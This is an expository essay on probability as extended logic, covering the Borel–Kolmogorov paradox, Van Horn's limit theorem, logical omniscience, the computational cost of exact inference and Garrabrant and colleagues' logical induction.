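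Premises with probability 0 lead to the same difficulty, which Jaynes discusses in section 15.7 as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a point lies somewhere on a globe, with equal areas equally probable, and we learn that it is on the Greenwich meridian, which runs from pole to pole. If we treat the meridian as the limit of a thin wedge between two lines of longitude, the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2, because the wedge is widest at the equator. If we treat it as the limit of a strip of constant width, the probability is 1/3. Both calculations are correct, and "the point is on the meridian" doesn't determine which to use.

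The policy turns the paradox into a question about the premise. It doesn't determine which limiting process is right, though a navigator who measured the longitude with a small error would have a reason to choose the wedge. It also doesn't help with universal laws, whose probability falls to 0 no matter what order we count the ravens in. Jaynes applies the policy less strictly in everyday calculations. He says he doesn't intend to be fanatical about it, and is happy to replace a sum by an integral once the finite calculation has settled the principle.

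### When the limit is guaranteed to exist

Van Horn's theorem yields only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, so he needs to take limits for most practical applications. In his example, x and y are unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and the premise is that y is less than x². The problem is to find the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)².

Van Horn turns this into a finite problem by cutting the ranges of x and y into n equal intervals each, with a letter for each interval. This divides the unit square into n² cells. The premise is that the point (x, y) is in one of the cells under the curve x², and the query is that it is in one of the cells under (1 − x)². The robot counts the cells that satisfy both and divides that count by the number that satisfy the premise.

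| Intervals on each side | Cells under both curves | Cells under x² | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 34 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 63 | 303 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 793 | 3,343 | 0.24 |

As the cells shrink, the counts become proportional to areas. The area under both curves is 1/12 and the area under x² is 1/3, so the limit is 1/4.

Van Horn proves that one often doesn't have to construct such a sequence for each problem. A truth assignment to infinitely many letters is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which can also encode the binary digits of x and y. Each formula mentions only finitely many letters, and he gives the set of sequences that satisfy it a size equal to the fraction of truth assignments to those letters that satisfy it. Measure theory, the general mathematics of length, area and volume, extends this notion of size to far more complicated sets, called measurable sets. His theorem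 covers any query and premise that correspond to measurable sets, as long as the premise's set has a size greater than 0. Some sequence of formulas then approximates both sets ever more closely, and the probabilities that the robot calculates from these formulas converge to the fraction of the premise's set that also lies in the query's set.

Any other sequence that approximates the same two sets in this way has the same limit, so the trouble with the Greenwich meridian can't arise. The answer still depends on the encoding. Equal areas are equally probable because the letters stand for the digits of x and y. If they stood for the digits of x² and y, the robot would weight the square differently, just as using the ratio of wine to water gave a different answer from using the ratio of water to wine.

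Van Horn lists several remaining problems. The theorem doesn't apply to premises of size 0, and these arise easily. For example, "all ravens are black" has size 0 as a premise about infinitely many unconnected ravens, so the theorem doesn't yet cover a robot that accepts it. A premise that links a single unknown tendency to the colours of finitely many ravens has a positive size, but the size shrinks to 0 as the number of ravens grows. His encoding also works only for bounded ranges such as 0 to 1, so a quantity that could be any real number needs a different one. He has no general method for constructing the approximating formulas for every computable probability distribution, and no language that describes the more complicated sets directly while keeping the probabilities computable. He reports some initial work on these last two problems and believes they can be solved.

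## What can a reasoner with limited computing power take from it?

Even when a premise fixes a probability exactly, someone still has to work it out. A person can therefore be unsure of something because they lack information or because they haven't done the computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows what program it runs may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell them how the coin landed. Or they may know the input but lack the time to work out what the program does with it, for example if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In that case, they could find the answer by thinking, without any new observation.

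Jaynes's theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty. Equivalent propositions must be equally plausible, and whatever the premise entails has probability 1, however long the proof. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. It causes no problems in the weather example, which has only four truth assignments, but in mathematics the premise often entails an answer that nobody can yet derive.

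### A digit of π

Let A be "the 87,653rd digit of π is 7", and let X contain ordinary arithmetic and a definition of π. X entails either A or ¬A, so P(A | X) is either 1 or 0. If A is true, Jaynes's robot must be as certain of A as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas most people who hadn't calculated the digit would give A a probability of 0.1.

The robot can reach 0.1 if its users leave out the definition of π. Let Y say only that one of the ten digits stands in that place. By the principle of indifference, each digit has probability 1/10. The robot can now treat a calculation as an experiment. Suppose a program prints the right digit with probability 0.99, and otherwise prints one of the nine wrong ones, all equally probable. If it prints a 7, Bayes' theorem gives

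P(A | printout ∧ Y) = 0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01/9) = 0.99

On the premise X, the printout couldn't have changed the probability at all.

People often reason from premises like Y, and Jaynes accepted similar shortcuts, such as ignoring where a ball lies in a shaken urn. But Y leaves out relevant information that the reasoner has, which desideratum IIIb forbids. Someone who has already worked out a lot about π also needs a more detailed premise, one containing exactly the consequences they have drawn so far, and that premise changes each time they draw another.

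### Pólya's mathematicians

The mathematicians Pólya describes apply weak syllogisms to conjectures they haven't proved yet. In his preface, however, Jaynes reserves plausible reasoning for problems that deduction can't solve because the necessary information is missing. By this standard, a conjecture that follows from the axioms is not a case for plausible reasoning, even if nobody has found the proof.

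According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is greater than 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, mathematicians had confirmed it for many individual exponents, and each success seemed to support the general claim. This reasoning follows the first weak syllogism. Let A be the theorem and B the case n = 5. Learning B should multiply the probability of A by 1/P(B | X). But B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so P(B | X) was already 1 and the probability of A doesn't change. Pólya's "fundamental inductive pattern" therefore has no effect in mathematics, the subject he took it from.

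### Undecidable propositions

Gödel also proved that some propositions of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms. In section 2.6, Jaynes finds this much less alarming than logicians did. He imagines two people who are the only witnesses to an event, contradict each other about it, and then die. One of them must have been lying, but nobody can determine which. In his view, undecidability only means that the available information is incomplete and the problem calls for inference.

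Jaynes's remark is right for the witnesses, but it is harder to apply in arithmetic. No general procedure can separate undecidable propositions from those that merely lack a known proof, so a reasoner often can't tell whether the remark applies.

Jaynes's policy of treating infinite sets as limits of finite ones causes a further problem. Consider the statement that no proof from the axioms of arithmetic ends in 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that they can't prove this. But we can number all possible proofs, and for each one a calculation confirms that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. Restricted to the first n proofs, the statement therefore has probability 1 for every n, so the limit is also 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves more generally that, with Gaifman's limit for "for all", every statement of arithmetic has probability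 1 if it is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 if it is false. To give undecidable statements probabilities in between, Jaynes would have to give up that limit.

### The cost of an exact answer

In a finite problem, the robot can always find the answer by going through all the truth assignments. For n letters there are 2ⁿ assignments, which is about a billion for 30 letters and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

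Cleverer methods can skip many assignments, but results in complexity theory suggest that none will be fast for every premise. If all possible assignments have positive weight, P(A | X) is 1 exactly when X entails A. To decide whether the probability is 1, the robot must therefore determine whether any assignment makes X true and A false. This problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem that asks whether a claim has no counterexample, provided a proposed counterexample is easy to check.

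Finding exact probabilities between 0 and 1 requires counting. In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check. Counting the truth assignments that satisfy a formula is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Van Horn's robot can't avoid this count, because multiplying a formula's probability on an empty premise by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

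Moving from deduction to plausibility can turn an easy problem into a hard one, because counting can be hard even where deduction is easy. Suppose a premise contains only conditionals between single letters, such as A → B and B → C. To find what follows from A, the robot follows the arrows, which is quick even with a million conditionals. But a 1983 result by Scott Provan and Michael Ball implies that counting the truth assignments allowed by this kind of premise is #P-complete.

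An approximate answer is often good enough. If the robot can draw 10,000 random assignments that satisfy X, the share that also satisfies A will typically be within about 0.005 of the exact probability. Finding assignments that satisfy X is the difficult part.

### Can a program expose a hidden contradiction?

Jaynes proposed testing premises for hidden contradictions by seeing whether a program that calculates probabilities from them crashes. He thought this achieved what one might have considered "impossible in view of Gödel's theorem". Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a test for propositional premises, because a truth table can also settle whether they are consistent. But the exact count that Jaynes's test requires can take as long as checking the truth table.

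Suppose the premise is that eleven guests each have their own room in a hotel with ten rooms. Anyone who counts guests and rooms sees the contradiction. A program that uses a letter for each statement "guest i has room j" has 110 letters and about 1.3 × 10³³ truth assignments to check. At a billion per second, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to find that none makes the premise true. Most programs that test for consistency use shortcuts based on a rule called resolution, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of resolution proofs of this contradiction grows exponentially with the number of rooms.

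Random sampling would make a consistent premise look inconsistent. With ten guests the premise is consistent, but only 3,628,800 of about 10³⁰ assignments satisfy it. A program that tried a few million at random would almost certainly find none, the same result it would get with eleven guests, where none exist.

The test isn't available when the premises contain the axioms of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can calculate probabilities that equal 1 for every theorem and add up correctly for incompatible statements. If such a program existed, we could go through all statements of arithmetic in order and add either the statement or its negation to a list, always choosing one that leaves the whole list with a positive probability. At least one of the two always does, and a sufficiently accurate calculation would confirm it. The list would then be a consistent theory that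 contains every statement of arithmetic or its negation, and Gödel showed that no program can produce one.

### Where independence helps

Many practical problems are far easier than these results suggest. When Jaynes's inspector tested fifty parts, there were about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of good and defective ones, but the robot only had to multiply the odds once for each part. This worked because the parts were independent given the machine that made them.

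Independence also reduces the number of probabilities someone has to supply. A disease and twenty symptoms, each present or absent, require 2,097,151 probabilities in general. If the symptoms are independent both in people with the disease and in people without it, 41 are enough, one for the disease and two for each symptom.

The dependencies can also form a chain. Suppose it rains with probability 0.6 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, and earlier days make no further difference. If the probability of rain on one day is p, the probability on the next is 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). Starting from a wet day, this gives 0.6, then 0.44, then 0.376. Thirty days have about a billion possible sequences of weather, but the robot needs only thirty such steps to find the probability of rain on the last day. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, extend this method to more complicated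 dependencies. The method remains fast for chains and trees, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in networks of arbitrary shape is again as hard as testing formulas for consistency.

An assumption of independence is information, so it belongs in the premise only if the reasoner has it. Suppose the odds on a disease are 1 to 100, and a positive test multiplies them by 10. Two independent positive tests raise the probability of disease to 0.5. If the second laboratory copied the first one's result, the probability is only about 0.09.

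### Weaker rules for unfinished thinking

None of this helps a mathematician who wants to say how plausible a conjecture is. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Good later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone. In his chess example, the rules determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player's opinion changes with further analysis. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a similar idea for an AI system that has to judge statements about its own probabilities. Such statements are deducible in principle, so an answer between 0 and 1 reflects "computational uncertainty".

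Leonard Savage had pointed out that, under the usual axioms, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must first calculate it, even if this costs more than the prize is worth. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), Hacking responds by tying the axioms to what a person knows, so that people have to be certain of a logical truth only if they know that it is one. Someone may be certain of A and of A → B but still unsure of B, because they haven't yet inferred B from them.

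For the digit of π, the weakened axioms permit the answer 0.1. The person knows that the ten possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But the axioms would equally permit a probability of 0.9 for a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind relax the rules until someone finds a proof, but don't determine what the probabilities should be before then.

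Logical omniscience causes trouble in empirical science too. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If the anomaly already had probability 1, conditioning on it can't raise the theory's probability. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, suggests that scientists learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the anomaly, and he treats this entailment as a further proposition that a reasoner can be unsure of. For example, suppose the theory starts with probability 0.1, and the entailment has probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Discovering the entailment then raises the theory's probability to 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. Garber's rules allow such a rise but don't require it, since they don't determine the 0.6 and the 0.2.

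### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues do constrain the probabilities, by imagining a market. Each day, a slow but reliable process outputs more theorems, and the reasoner sets a price for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the statement's probability. Traders are programs that buy or sell shares based on the prices. Each trader's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

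We value a trader's shares under every truth assignment consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across these valuations, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would gain 50 cents a day once the theorem appeared. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody can ever settle. Suppose the process has published A ∨ B, but neither A nor B is provable, and A is priced at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the statements is true. To stop traders from repeating this purchase, the two prices must rise until they add up to at least $1, as the rule for "or" requires.

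Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such prices. It combines more and more traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing that day. These prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" when it was priced below 50 cents, sell it at 50 cents or more, and profit whatever the price was.

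Every price converges, and the limits obey the rules of probability. The prices of theorems approach 1, those of refutable statements approach 0, and those of undecidable statements converge to values in between, as Jaynes expected. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run. The price on day n of "run n outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1, even if the run would take centuries. If no trader can find a pattern in a sequence of increasingly remote digits of π, the criterion makes the price of "this digit is a 7" approach 10 cents, a value that Hacking's rules allowed but did not require.

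Logical induction doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. One could replace all the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. On one of those days, A and ¬A might each cost 90 cents. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below a dollar, the day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. If a program could, one could decide whether any statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price was too low for the statement to be a theorem.

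Mercier and colleagues consider a probability useless in practice if a program only approaches it in the limit, because nobody can tell how close the current value is. This applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices. The inductor can learn patterns early, but there is also no guarantee of when it will start doing so. Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm impractical.

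A logical inductor also has no way of choosing which questions to work on. If naming a digit of π correctly wins $10, a guess is worth $1 on average, so the digit is worth calculating if this costs less than $9. That decision is easy because the cost is known in advance. A mathematician deciding whether to spend another year on a conjecture doesn't know how much work it will take, and there is no way to make a logical inductor concentrate on that conjecture.
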